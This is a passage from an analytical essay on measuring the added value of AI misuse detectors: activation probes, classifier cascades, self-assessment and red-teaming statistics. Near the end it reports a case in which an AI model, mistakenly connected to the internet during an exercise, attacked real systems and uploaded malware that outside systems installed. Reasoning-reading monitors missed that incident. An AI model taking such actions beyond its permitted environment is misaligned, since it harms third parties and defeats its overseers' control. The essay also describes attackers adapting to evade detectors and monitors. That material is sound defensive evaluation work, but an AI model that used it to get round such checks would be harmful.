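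The theorem shows that such datasets exist, not that they are common. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) dispute the usual explanation in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*. They attribute the failure to the kind of model being fitted, a weighted sum with a single cut-off, rather than to the training algorithm or its measure of error. A developer might therefore avoid the worst case with a more flexible model. But no model can distinguish a mislabelled conversation from a real miss if nothing in the training data separates them, so checking the labels before training on the errors is still worthwhile.

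### Scores from models that haven't seen the case

Even with perfect labels, a detector's scores on its own training data overstate how well it will do on new attacks. Suppose the primary detector catches 99% of the attacks it was trained on but only 90% of new ones. An ensemble fitted to the training scores will give the primary detector too much weight. It will also have only a tenth as many misses to learn from as the same number of new attacks would provide, and it needs those misses to learn when the new signal helps.

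Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, proposed fitting the combination to predictions for cases that the component models had not seen. For a misuse detector, the procedure would be:

1. Divide the labelled conversations into ten groups, keeping each attack family within one group.
2. Train the primary detector and the new signal on nine of the groups, and use them to score the tenth.
3. Repeat this until every conversation has a pair of scores from models that never saw it.
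4. Fit the ensemble to those scores.
5. Retrain both components on all the data before using them.

If retraining the primary detector ten times would take too much computing, the developer can use only conversations collected after its training ended.

A new signal looks more useful than it is when the developer trains it on the same conversations used to compare it with an established detector. The remedy is to score each conversation with a model trained without it. Tibshirani and Efron (2002), in *Pre-validation and inference in microarrays*, proposed this approach for medical predictors, and Höfling and Tibshirani (2008), in *A Study of Pre-Validation*, give an example. They tested whether a predictor built from measurements of 4,918 genes in 78 women with breast cancer would add to six ordinary clinical measures, such as tumour size. When they built and tested the predictor on the same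 women, the likelihood-ratio statistic was 39.3, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. When each woman's prediction came from a model fitted without her, the statistic was 1.2.

Höfling and Tibshirani also found that standard significance tests on these fairer predictions are still somewhat biased. They recommend shuffling the data many times and repeating the whole procedure each time to see how large a gain can arise by chance.

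If the developer also chooses among signals or tunes settings, they must make those choices without the test cases too. Nested cross-validation does this with two loops. In each round of the outer loop, the developer sets aside some attacks, makes every choice in an inner loop using only the rest, and then tests the result on the attacks set aside. Varma and Simon found that this gave an almost unbiased estimate of the error on new patients. The estimate applies to the whole procedure, including the search for the best signal, and the developer may end up with different signals in different rounds.

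Which examples the developer holds out for testing matters as much as how they are held out. If near-copies of an attack are in both the training and the test data, the test mostly measures memorization. The developer can divide the data in several sensible ways.

- Setting aside whole attack families shows how the signal handles techniques it has never seen.
- Setting aside everything written by certain red-teamers guards against learning their personal habits, since people tend to reuse phrasing and favourite topics.
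- Training on attacks from before a certain date and testing on later ones comes closest to what the operator will face, provided the primary detector also dates from before the cut-off.

Attack families held out of the new signal's training data also need to be held out of the primary detector's. Suppose the primary detector catches 95% of attacks from familiar families and the new signal catches 60% of the rest, a gain of 3 percentage points. On unfamiliar families, the primary detector might catch only 60% and the signal 25% of the rest. The signal's recall on the primary detector's misses has fallen by more than half, but the gain in overall recall is now 10 points. A developer who held families out of only the signal's training data would underestimate this gain.

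### Using a test set more than once

Developers who see a disappointing test result usually change something and test again. After enough attempts, they have fitted their signal to the test set without ever training on it.

Developers can prevent this by fixing the analysis before they look at the test misses. They write down the version of the signal, the false-positive budget, the rule for combining the two detectors, the families to hold out and the result that would count as success. But research rarely follows a plan. On a Google blog, Moritz Hardt pointed out that each choice based on earlier results multiplies the number of possible analyses, so it is often hard to describe them all beforehand. A developer who thought of a new signal while reading the 20 misses has already used them, regardless of the written plan.

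*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to reuse test data safely. The analyst never sees the test data, called the holdout, and can only submit questions to an algorithm. If the answer on the holdout is close to the answer on the training data, the algorithm returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new. Otherwise it returns the holdout answer with a little random noise added. The analyst can then discover that an idea has failed without learning enough about individual cases to fit the next idea to them.

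The protection depends on the size of the holdout. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows with the square of the number of cases, so a holdout a tenth as large can handle a hundredth as many. Twenty misses are too few because, for a signal that catches 10% of misses, the sampling error is 7 percentage points, and the algorithm would have to treat differences of that size as agreement. *The Generic Holdout* proposes returning only yes or no. A company could adopt a simple version of this by having a separate team keep the newest misses, limit the number of attempts, and tell developers only whether a signal passed.

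### Known and unseen variants

An early experiment, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), compared attacks a defence had seen with variations it had not. The researchers wanted to know how quickly an operator could block a new type of attack after finding one example. They used six attack strategies against three models, including GPT-4o, all now long out of date. For each strategy, a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the one example, and the researchers used these to retrain a classifier that screened users' requests.

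The retrained classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and that of unseen variants of the same strategies by 93.6%. The share of attack success that remained was therefore about 16 times as high for the unseen variants. A cruder defence, which blocked requests matching certain text patterns, also did well on the known variants but lost more of its effect on the unseen ones.

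Peng and colleagues set the retrained classifier's threshold to keep refusals at their previous rate, so the comparison is fairer than most. Some of the improvement may still be due to the harmless queries used in retraining, which came from the same public collection as those used to measure refusals. The unseen variants were also closely related to the known ones, and the experiment did not test a strategy that was entirely absent from the training data.

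A more recent study, Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), trained activation probes on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless requests. Many of the attacks were instructions planted in data that an AI agent reads. A probe on Llama 3.1 had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Across four models, the drop was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

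Accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on others. It fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. Performance on a given held-out dataset also depended on the model. A probe on Llama 3.1 caught 98.9% of the attacks in one collection, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

A likely reason is that the probes partly learned to recognise the datasets. Eleven of the 17 collections used in the held-out tests contain only attacks or only harmless requests, so anything that identifies the source also reveals whether the request is an attack. A separate classifier could name the source of a request 96.6% of the time from features of the model's activations. Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the drop, because removing the 14 that the study identified barely changed the AUC. Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise better also failed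 to close the gap, and the best of them improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

Some detectors do generalise to unseen attack families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers left out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks in the missing family, with no false alarms. Attacks in all four families share the same narrow goal, which may leave a common trace however the attacker words the request, but misuse in general has no single goal.

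The tests produced no false alarms, but each included only about 1,000 benign prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, three times the 0.1% that some companies aim for. The benign prompts were also drawn at random from the same collection used for training, so only the attacks were of a new kind.

All these experiments measure how well a detector does on its own, so they leave its incremental value on unseen attacks unknown.

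### What a patch is worth

Blocking known misses may be useful even if the improvement doesn't generalise, because attackers copy methods from one another and a method that worked last month will probably turn up again. Peng and colleagues built their case for rapid response on this, but they say it suits misuse in which each failure does limited harm, since a repair after the first harmful answer comes too late if that answer could cause a disaster.

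The objection is sound, but it supports using a patch, and the value of a patch depends on how often the known attacks return. Suppose that, among attacks the primary detector misses, a patch catches 95% of those from known families and 5% of those from new families, while a more general signal catches 40% of each.

| Next 100 attacks the primary detector would miss | Caught by the patch | Caught by the general signal |
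|---|---|---|
| 80 from known families, 20 from new ones | 77 | 40 |
| 40 from known families, 60 from new ones | 41 | 40 |
| 10 from known families, 90 from new ones | 14 | 40 |

A test on known misses would give 95% for the patch and 40% for the signal in every row. The patch is the better choice only while known attacks make up more than about 39% of the misses, and that share may fall quickly if attackers abandon methods that stop working.

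Patching a detector against one attack family can also weaken it against other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues studied a detector that compares each prompt with a reference set of 1,600 harmless and harmful examples. They replaced 200 of the harmful examples with ones resembling an attack family that the detector mostly missed on three of the four models, then reset the threshold for a false-positive rate of 5%. The last column gives the change in average recall, with all twelve families weighted equally.

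| Model protected | Recall on the patched family | Average recall on the other eleven | Change over all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4% → 71% | 61% → 56% | +1.3 points |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% → 100% | 79% → 73% | +3.0 points |
| Vicuna | 1% → 100% | 56% → 49% | +1.7 points |
| Mistral | 44% → 32% | 47% → 10% | −35.5 points |

On Llama 3, average recall rose by only 3 points, but a developer who tested only the patched family would report that the patch had solved the problem. On Mistral, the patch did serious damage. Replacing the same 200 examples with ordinary harmful ones did not improve recall on the target family for any of the models, so the improvements came from the patch's new examples. An operator who added examples without removing any might lose less on the other families, and other kinds of detector may respond differently.

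An operator can judge a patch by testing it on fresh attacks from the patched family and checking recall on all other families at the same false-positive budget. A signal that is supposed to generalise has to work on families that were not used in its development or training. If its developers trained it on known misses, the control that gives the primary detector the same extra data is especially important.

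## What have experiments on AI misuse detectors found?

AI companies have published many tests of single detectors, but few that added a signal to an existing detector while holding false alarms constant. The best example is Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, which are text classifiers trained to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

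### A probe combined with a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested three detectors, alone and in pairs, on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to obtain weapons information.

| Detector | What it reads | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from every layer | Claude Sonnet 4, the model being protected |
| Small classifier | Text | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Extra-small classifier | Text | An internal model about a third of the size |

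The team used only exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts were not in the training data. A language model graded each reply by how much harmful detail it contained. An attack counted as a success if the reply was harmful and the detector never flagged it while it was being written. This rule may make the detectors look slightly better than they are, because a flag near the end of a harmful reply counts as a successful defence.

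The team set thresholds so that each single detector and each pair would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. This is the matched comparison described earlier, so a pair that stops more attacks than the small classifier is a real improvement on it.

The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, which was better than the extra-small classifier and almost as good as the small one. The probe and the small classifier together had the lowest attack success rate of any combination, substantially lower than either had alone. Pairing the two text classifiers improved results only modestly and took more computation.

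This is good evidence that a probe can catch additional attacks within a fixed budget, but it is based on few cases. If the 1.4% is a share of all 7,000 exchanges, the probe missed about 100, and the small classifier missed slightly fewer. Those misses are also unlikely to be independent, since a red-teamer who finds an attack that works will probably try it again. If 90 misses came from nine people, ten each, with a correlation of 0.5 within each person's attempts, they would provide about as much information as 16 independent misses.

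Each pair's combined score was a weighted average of the two detectors' scores, and the team chose the weights that worked best on the test exchanges. Tuning on test data usually exaggerates a gain, but it probably had little effect here because each pair had only one number to tune, equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier, and the pair of text classifiers was also tuned on the test data.

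### Why the probe helped

To find out why the small classifier worked better with the probe than with the extra-small classifier, Cunningham and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which measure how similarly two detectors order the same exchanges. They used only the red-team exchanges, which is sensible because including benign conversations would raise the correlation between any two detectors that work. The small classifier's ranking correlated less with the probe's than with the extra-small classifier's, which the team took as a sign that the probe uses complementary signals. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, makes the stronger claim that each detector appears to detect things the other can't.

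The correlation between the detectors alone doesn't establish that they miss different attacks. It covers all 7,000 exchanges, and only about 1% of those are successful attacks. Two detectors could rank the other exchanges quite differently and still miss the same attacks.

Noise also lowers correlations. If two scores measure the same thing, their correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two scores with reliabilities of 0.9 have a correlation of 0.9, but if one has a reliability of 0.6, the correlation drops to 0.73. A low correlation can therefore mean that one detector is noisy. Noise is unlikely to fully explain the low correlation here, because the probe stopped more attacks than the extra-small classifier, and a noisier version of the same detector should have stopped fewer.

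A more plausible rival explanation is that the probe may have helped because Claude Sonnet 4, whose activations it reads, understands the text better than Haiku 4.5 does, and not because activations contain a different kind of evidence. Sonnet 4 belongs to a larger class of model than Haiku, and an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham and colleagues, which compared detectors that use little compute, gives some reason to think model size matters. Classifiers made by retraining only the last layers of a large model did much better on unfamiliar attacks than their results on familiar data suggested, and the researchers attributed this to the size of the underlying model.

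Two further pairs would help to separate these explanations. One is the small classifier with a retrained copy of itself, the second-copy control. The other is the small classifier with a text classifier built on Sonnet 4. The team had already trained one of those, because it used that classifier's scores as the labels for training the probe. (The labels themselves probably don't explain the gain, since ordinary labels worked about as well.)

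An operator whose primary detector resembles the small classifier has little need to know why the probe helps, because the probe takes so little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The reason would matter more to an operator whose text classifier was already as large as the protected model, because a probe that helps only by drawing on a larger model might then add little.

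Adding the probe may also cause more false alarms for particular users. The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the small classifier did, although both flagged the same share of general conversations. Even if the pair stays within an overall limit of 0.1%, it could interrupt chemists and biologists more often than before. To find out, an operator would need to measure false alarms separately on scientific requests.

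### The production system

Anthropic then combined the probe with a text classifier based on Haiku 4.5 in the production cascade described earlier. In a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the cascade marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. The paper compares the cascade with three earlier systems.

| System | Computing, relative to the oldest | Refusals on real traffic |
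|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for its original classifiers in 2025. Based on the table, the probe does not seem responsible for the drop, because the cascade of two text classifiers already refused only 0.036% of queries. The version with the probe refused more, but that may mean little, since the systems protected different models and perhaps faced different traffic. The probe's clear benefit in the table is that it cut computing by a factor of eight.

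The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, though Anthropic also calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. Some of the refused queries may have been real attacks, so the share of harmless queries refused could be slightly lower. For the same reason, the shadow test can't show how many additional attacks the probe caught. Anthropic's evidence for that comes from the set of 7,000 exchanges and a separate red-teaming programme.

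### Weak detectors in front of strong ones

In a cascade where the first stage only decides which inputs reach the second stage, a weak detector can't catch anything the strong one misses. It can still remove false alarms, and Cunningham and colleagues gave this as the reason the cascade in their earlier study sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone.

The detectors were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for help with biological weapons. The test attacks included about 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts from red-teaming. The strongest detector was a fully retrained large model. The detector that used the least computing was a probe that kept a running average of its score as it moved through the text. It was assumed to need 0.1% of the large model's computing, and on its own it performed about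 as well as separate classifiers that needed between 2% and 9%.

The computing for a cascade is

total = first stage + f × second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. With the probe in front and f at 5%, the total is 0.1% + 5%, or about a twentieth of what it would take to run the large model on everything. The researchers found that the best first stages cut computing by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing performance.

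In the running example, adding a weak first stage can improve on the strong primary detector alone. At its lower threshold, the primary detector catches 925 attacks and raises 1,400 false alarms. Suppose the first stage screens out 400 of those false alarms but only 9 of the attacks. The cascade then catches 916 attacks with 1,000 false alarms. The primary detector alone catches 900 attacks with that many false alarms.

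A good first stage flags the same attacks as the primary detector but different benign conversations. An operator using the either-flags rule wants nearly the opposite, because a signal then helps by catching attacks the primary detector misses. A developer who rejects a signal because it catches none of those attacks may therefore be discarding a useful first stage.

The improvement in Anthropic's study was small, and its size in real use is hard to predict. The benign test prompts included a collection full of borderline requests, which cause false alarms far more often than ordinary requests do. A first stage that removes many of these false alarms may remove fewer in ordinary traffic. The researchers also included only red-teaming prompts that had produced a harmful reply according to another Anthropic classifier, so the test omitted any attack that fooled that classifier.

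### Google's cascade

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks gives the probe more influence on the final decision. The system treats a request as benign if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. It uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the request and gives a yes-or-no verdict, only for scores in between. The probe can therefore catch an attack that Flash would miss if the probe's score is above the upper limit, and prevent a false alarm that Flash would raise if the score is below the lower one.

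The best probes were about as accurate as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that sent 8% of requests to Flash had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, and another still had a lower error rate than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The researchers warn that the error bars are wide, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

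The error rate in these comparisons is a weighted average of missed attacks and false alarms that gives the most weight to false alarms in ordinary traffic. An operator can't tell from a lower average how many of Flash's misses the probe caught, because the cascade could lower the average mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Flash also returns a verdict without a score, so the researchers could not lower its threshold to match the cascade's false-positive rate.

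The comparison may also somewhat favor the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of the task, while Flash was only given instructions. The researchers tried eight other sets of instructions without a significant improvement, so careless wording probably doesn't explain Flash's results. A version of Flash trained on the probe's examples would have been a stronger baseline.

In other respects the test is unusually demanding, because every test set differs from the data used for training and choosing thresholds. Four of the nine sets contain kinds of data that the researchers did not use during development.

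| Test set | Similar data used in training? | Similar data used to choose thresholds? |
|---|---|---|
| Short benign prompts unrelated to hacking | Yes | Yes |
| Short benign prompts that resemble attacks | Yes | No |
| Benign conversations that resemble attacks | Yes | No |
| Long ordinary traffic | No | No |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | No |
| Long attacks | No | No |
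| Existing jailbreaks | No | No |
| Attacks written by an automated red-teamer | No | No |

Long prompts were a particular problem because a probe that averages its score over every token can miss a short harmful passage in a long document, where the harmless text lowers the average. Training on long prompts would have helped but took more than ten times as much computing, so the researchers redesigned the probe to respond to the highest-scoring parts of the text. An operator who tested an older design only on short prompts could easily overestimate what it would add in long coding sessions.

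Kramár and colleagues also found that the performance of probes with the same design and training data varied considerably with their random starting point. They trained many probes and kept the best performers on separate validation data. This is a reasonable way to build a probe, but a fair ablation would have to give the primary detector as many attempts.

### Features that added almost nothing

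Several experiments tried to improve a detector by adding features calculated from information it already had. One source of such features is a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to a recognisable concept, which might make harmful requests easier to detect.

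In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether probes based on sparse autoencoders add value to ordinary probes. For each of 113 classification tasks, few of them about misuse, they selected the ordinary probe that did best on validation data. They then added the sparse autoencoder probes to the candidates and repeated the selection. They also made the tasks harder by using few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data.

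The new probes were the best choice on some datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve the toolbox. A tool that is occasionally the best helps practitioners only if they can tell from the validation data when to use it. Reporting only the datasets where the new probes did best would have made them look much more useful.

A Google DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), which tested ways of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of data, while probes limited to a few autoencoder features generalised noticeably worse. This is mainly evidence against replacing the linear probe with the features, because the probe missed so few harmful requests that adding the features to it could hardly have helped.

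*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) reports the most recent null result. The baseline converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and applies a simple linear classifier. Qiu and Li then added features describing where the text lies relative to clusters of known harmful and benign examples. Some of these features were designed to reduce misses by marking regions where the detector had missed many attacks. The table compares the baseline with the version that had the most features.

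| Test collection | AUC | Attacks missed | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.9874 → 0.9878 | 6.07% → 4.78% | 4.99% → 5.91% |
| WildJailbreak | 0.9906 → 0.9908 | 4.51% → 3.65% | 4.42% → 5.70% |
| BeaverTailsQA | 0.8938 → 0.8954 | 18.57% → 16.99% | 16.75% → 18.73% |

The features reduced misses in all three collections, by about a fifth in the first two, but false alarms rose each time. AUC barely changed, which suggests that the baseline could have achieved much the same result by lowering its threshold. Reporting only the misses would therefore have made the features look useful. Qiu and Li tested three versions with added features on four collections. Misses fell in nine comparisons, and false alarms rose in all nine.

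The tradeoff looks even worse at realistic rates of misuse. In WildGuardMix, the added features caught an additional 1.29% of the attacks and flagged an additional 0.92% of the benign texts. At those rates, the running example of 1,000 attacks and 1,000,000 benign conversations would have 13 more attacks caught and 9,200 more false alarms, or about 700 false alarms for each extra attack caught.

The new features are calculated from the embedding, so they could help only if the classifier had failed to extract some of the information in it. The same is true of activations when the classifier has the full text. Qiu and Li had already adjusted the embeddings to separate harmful texts from benign ones, so the classifier probably missed little. However, the experiment used only one random starting point, and an improvement confined to false-positive rates of 0.1% or less would barely change AUC.

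### Self-assessment and the agreement problem

The activation probes and added features above all produce scores that people have to interpret or combine. A model can instead describe in words what may be wrong with a conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude do this. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the case, with a sentence of explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model reuses the intermediate results it kept from processing the conversation.

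On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier considered high priority, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they help in deciding whether self-assessment could replace it at a lower cost. The 94% suggests that it could do so fairly well for high-priority conversations.

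The published percentages don't measure what self-assessment would add to the stronger classifier. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 conversations and leaves a million unflagged, and self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000 and 10,000 of the million. If the classifier's verdicts are also the standard for false positives, all 10,000 count as mistakes. The published percentages would be 78% and 1% whether 100 of those 10,000 were attacks that the classifier missed or none were.

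The 1% false-positive rate is also ten times the rate at which Anthropic compared its blocking classifiers. Applying it to every conversation would give reviewers far more to read, which may be why the assessment includes a priority score. Operators could review only the top of the list, but they would need to know how many new attacks it contains.

Zhang and colleagues say that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is the right kind of evidence of added value, because it concerns misuse that the existing system had missed in real traffic. However, they don't give a number of cases in their summary, and "large-scale" could describe thousands of unrelated users or one organised group sending thousands of requests. An operator would also want to know how many harmless conversations reviewers read to find the misuse, and whether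 the other methods would have found it if reviewers had spent the same time on the next most suspicious cases those methods ranked.

The value of self-assessment is also hard to measure because Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers. If those classifiers learn to catch what self-assessment discovered, a later leave-one-out test will show that removing self-assessment loses very little. That result would be accurate for the current system but would not measure how much self-assessment had improved it. An operator could account for this by recording which method found each new attack family first.

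### Evidence spread over many messages

Qiu and Li also tested adding conversation history, which gave much better results than their added features. They used a collection of attacks whose instructions are spread over several messages, and a detector that compares each text with typical harmful and benign examples. One version of the detector read only the latest message, and the other read all the user's messages so far. Either version flagged a conversation if any message pushed the score above the threshold.

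| What the detector read | Attacks missed, of 568 | Benign conversations flagged, of 328 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 36 | 168 |
| All messages so far | 24 | 72 |

Including the conversation history reduced both false alarms and misses. Changing the threshold of the version that reads only the latest message could not have done this, because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms can never reduce misses. So history, unlike the added features, did not reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

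Some of the gain may come from how Qiu and Li built the detector. They developed it on complete prompts, which resemble a full history more than a single message, so a detector trained on single messages might have been a stronger baseline. Even with history, it flagged 22% of benign conversations, though many of those deliberately contained alarming vocabulary. The embedding classifier, tested in the same way, flagged every conversation, with or without history, so an operator would have had to reset its threshold before using it to measure the value of history.

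History can add more when it extends across conversations. Suppose one account in 10,000 is engaged in misuse, and each of its requests is of a kind only 1.2 times as common among misusers as among other users. One such request is very weak evidence, but 50 independent ones multiply the odds of misuse by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, which makes it almost an even chance that the account belongs to a misuser. Real requests are not independent, because a legitimate security researcher also sends many similar ones. If the 50 requests carried only as much information as 10 independent ones, the factor would be about 6.

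Patterns across accounts can contain information that individual conversations don't. An early example came from Clio, a system Anthropic introduced in 2024 that summarises conversations and groups similar ones so that analysts can look for patterns without reading individual chats. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so even a perfect detector of harmful conversations would have missed the network. However, one case can't show how often patterns across accounts add new information.

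Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's latest product of this kind, entered public beta on 24 November 2026. According to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026), it helps business customers whose data Anthropic doesn't retain to find misuse spread across many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. There seems to be no public figure yet for how much misuse it finds that checks on single requests miss. It may be hard to produce one, since Anthropic can't search for missed attacks in conversations it doesn't hold. Customers would have to do the counting or agree to share the totals.

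Anyone who publishes a figure will need to choose the unit carefully. If a new signal detects one campaign of 5,000 requests that the existing detector missed, that could count as 5,000 extra catches or one. Counting requests would let a single prolific user make a signal look valuable. Counting accounts or campaigns is closer to what operators care about, and they should count false alarms the same way, by the number of innocent accounts flagged.

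### When a monitor believes the explanation

A language model that weighs evidence to reach a verdict could trust evidence it shouldn't, as the psychologists who were given Rorschach results did. Anthropic found a likely example when it investigated the four incidents mentioned earlier, in which its own models reached the open internet and attacked real computer systems. The monitors involved look for misconduct by the model rather than by a user, but they also have to assess whether what they read is reliable.

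Anthropic published its assessment in September 2026. All four incidents took place during cybersecurity exercises in which the models had been told they had no internet access, although a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

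The company then tested whether its current monitors would have caught the incidents.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that can block actions live | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Claude Fable 5's classifiers for cyber misuse | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Classifiers for dangerous autonomous actions | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident, caught the others |

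The monitors that read the reasoning missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and the incident as causing no real harm.

This does not establish that access to the reasoning lowered detection. The monitors in the table differ in purpose and construction as well as in what they read, so the others' success doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. Measuring that effect would require running the same monitor twice on the same transcripts, once with the reasoning visible and once with it hidden. Even if the reasoning hurt detection in this case, it might help in most cases, and a handful of incidents is too few to tell.

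Another of Anthropic's experiments comes close to that comparison, with the model itself as the judge. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual responses that outside systems had returned during the incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident, when its context included the whole history of the task and its own earlier explanations.

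## Does the gain last when attackers adapt to the new signal?

Most of the experiments described so far replayed attacks that people had devised against other systems. Those attackers had no reason to avoid the new signal, which usually didn't exist yet. Once an operator adds it, the people it blocks will try something else. Medical research offers little guidance on this problem because tumours don't change their appearance to evade a new type of scan.

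### What a fixed set of attacks leaves out

Suppose the primary detector's 100 misses in case B come from ten attack families, with ten misses in each, and the new signal flags 60 of them. Conditional recall is 60% whether the signal flags about six misses in every family or all the misses in six families and none in the other four. If the flags are spread evenly, attackers need about 2.5 times as many attempts for each success, and every failure gives the operator another chance to notice the account. If the flags are concentrated in six families, attackers who discover the other four will switch to them, and the signal will catch almost nothing.

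Adaptation can also help the operator, because an attack altered to get past the new signal may be easier for the primary detector to catch. Testing on a fixed set of attacks can't show this effect either.

Another problem is that attacks collected against an old system are often the ones that beat it, which makes almost any other system look better. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment that shows how strong this effect can be. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview, a now long-outdated model, at five settings that gave it different amounts of compute for reasoning. They found 20 successful attacks on each setting, and the researchers then tried each attack on the other four.

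| Reasoning setting | Average attempts per successful attack | Share resisted of the 80 attacks found on other settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least computing) | 11.0 | 64% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 70% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 79% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 80% |
| 5 (most computing) | 22.6 | 81% |

Setting 1 was the easiest to attack directly, yet 64% of the attacks that had succeeded against the other settings failed against it. Some of those attacks had probably succeeded by luck, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. The defence here was the model's refusals, but testing only attacks that have already succeeded affects results for detectors too. A retrained copy of the primary detector would also benefit from this selection, which is another reason to include the second-copy control.

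Settings 3 to 5 look equally strong in the last column, but red-teamers needed more attempts to beat setting 5 than to beat setting 3 or 4. With only 20 successes per setting, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Four rounds of red-teaming

Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack four versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers directly, so the attackers could adapt to how the system responded. They tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper defines a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, with those answers scoring at least half as high for harmful detail as answers from a model without safeguards.

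| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Cascade with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The version with the probe has the lowest rate, but the counts are too small to show that the probe helped. If two systems were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would be equally likely to turn up in any query, and the number found in one system would follow a binomial distribution. The two cascades had six vulnerabilities between them, and the one with the probe received 198/(198 + 569), or 25.8%, of their queries. The chance that it would have at most one of the six is

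0.742⁶ + 6 × 0.258 × 0.742⁵ = 0.167 + 0.348 = 0.51

If the two systems were equally robust, a result this favourable to the probe would still occur about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.01 to 5, so the version with the probe could be far harder to break, or it could be broken at up to about five times the rate of the other.

The comparison between the oldest and newest systems is also inconclusive. They had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the newest received 22.2% of the queries, so the chance of at most one is

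0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ = 0.030 + 0.119 = 0.15

The three newer systems all read the request and reply together. Combined, they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, and the corresponding probability is 0.045. This suggests that reading the whole exchange may help, but the evidence is weaker because we chose the grouping after seeing the counts. This comparison doesn't test the probe. The calculations also treat the vulnerabilities as independent, so the evidence is weaker still if one person found several.

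If the true rates match the observed ones, an experiment would need about 6 million queries against each of the two cascades to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the one-sided 5% level. The cascade with the probe received about 200,000.

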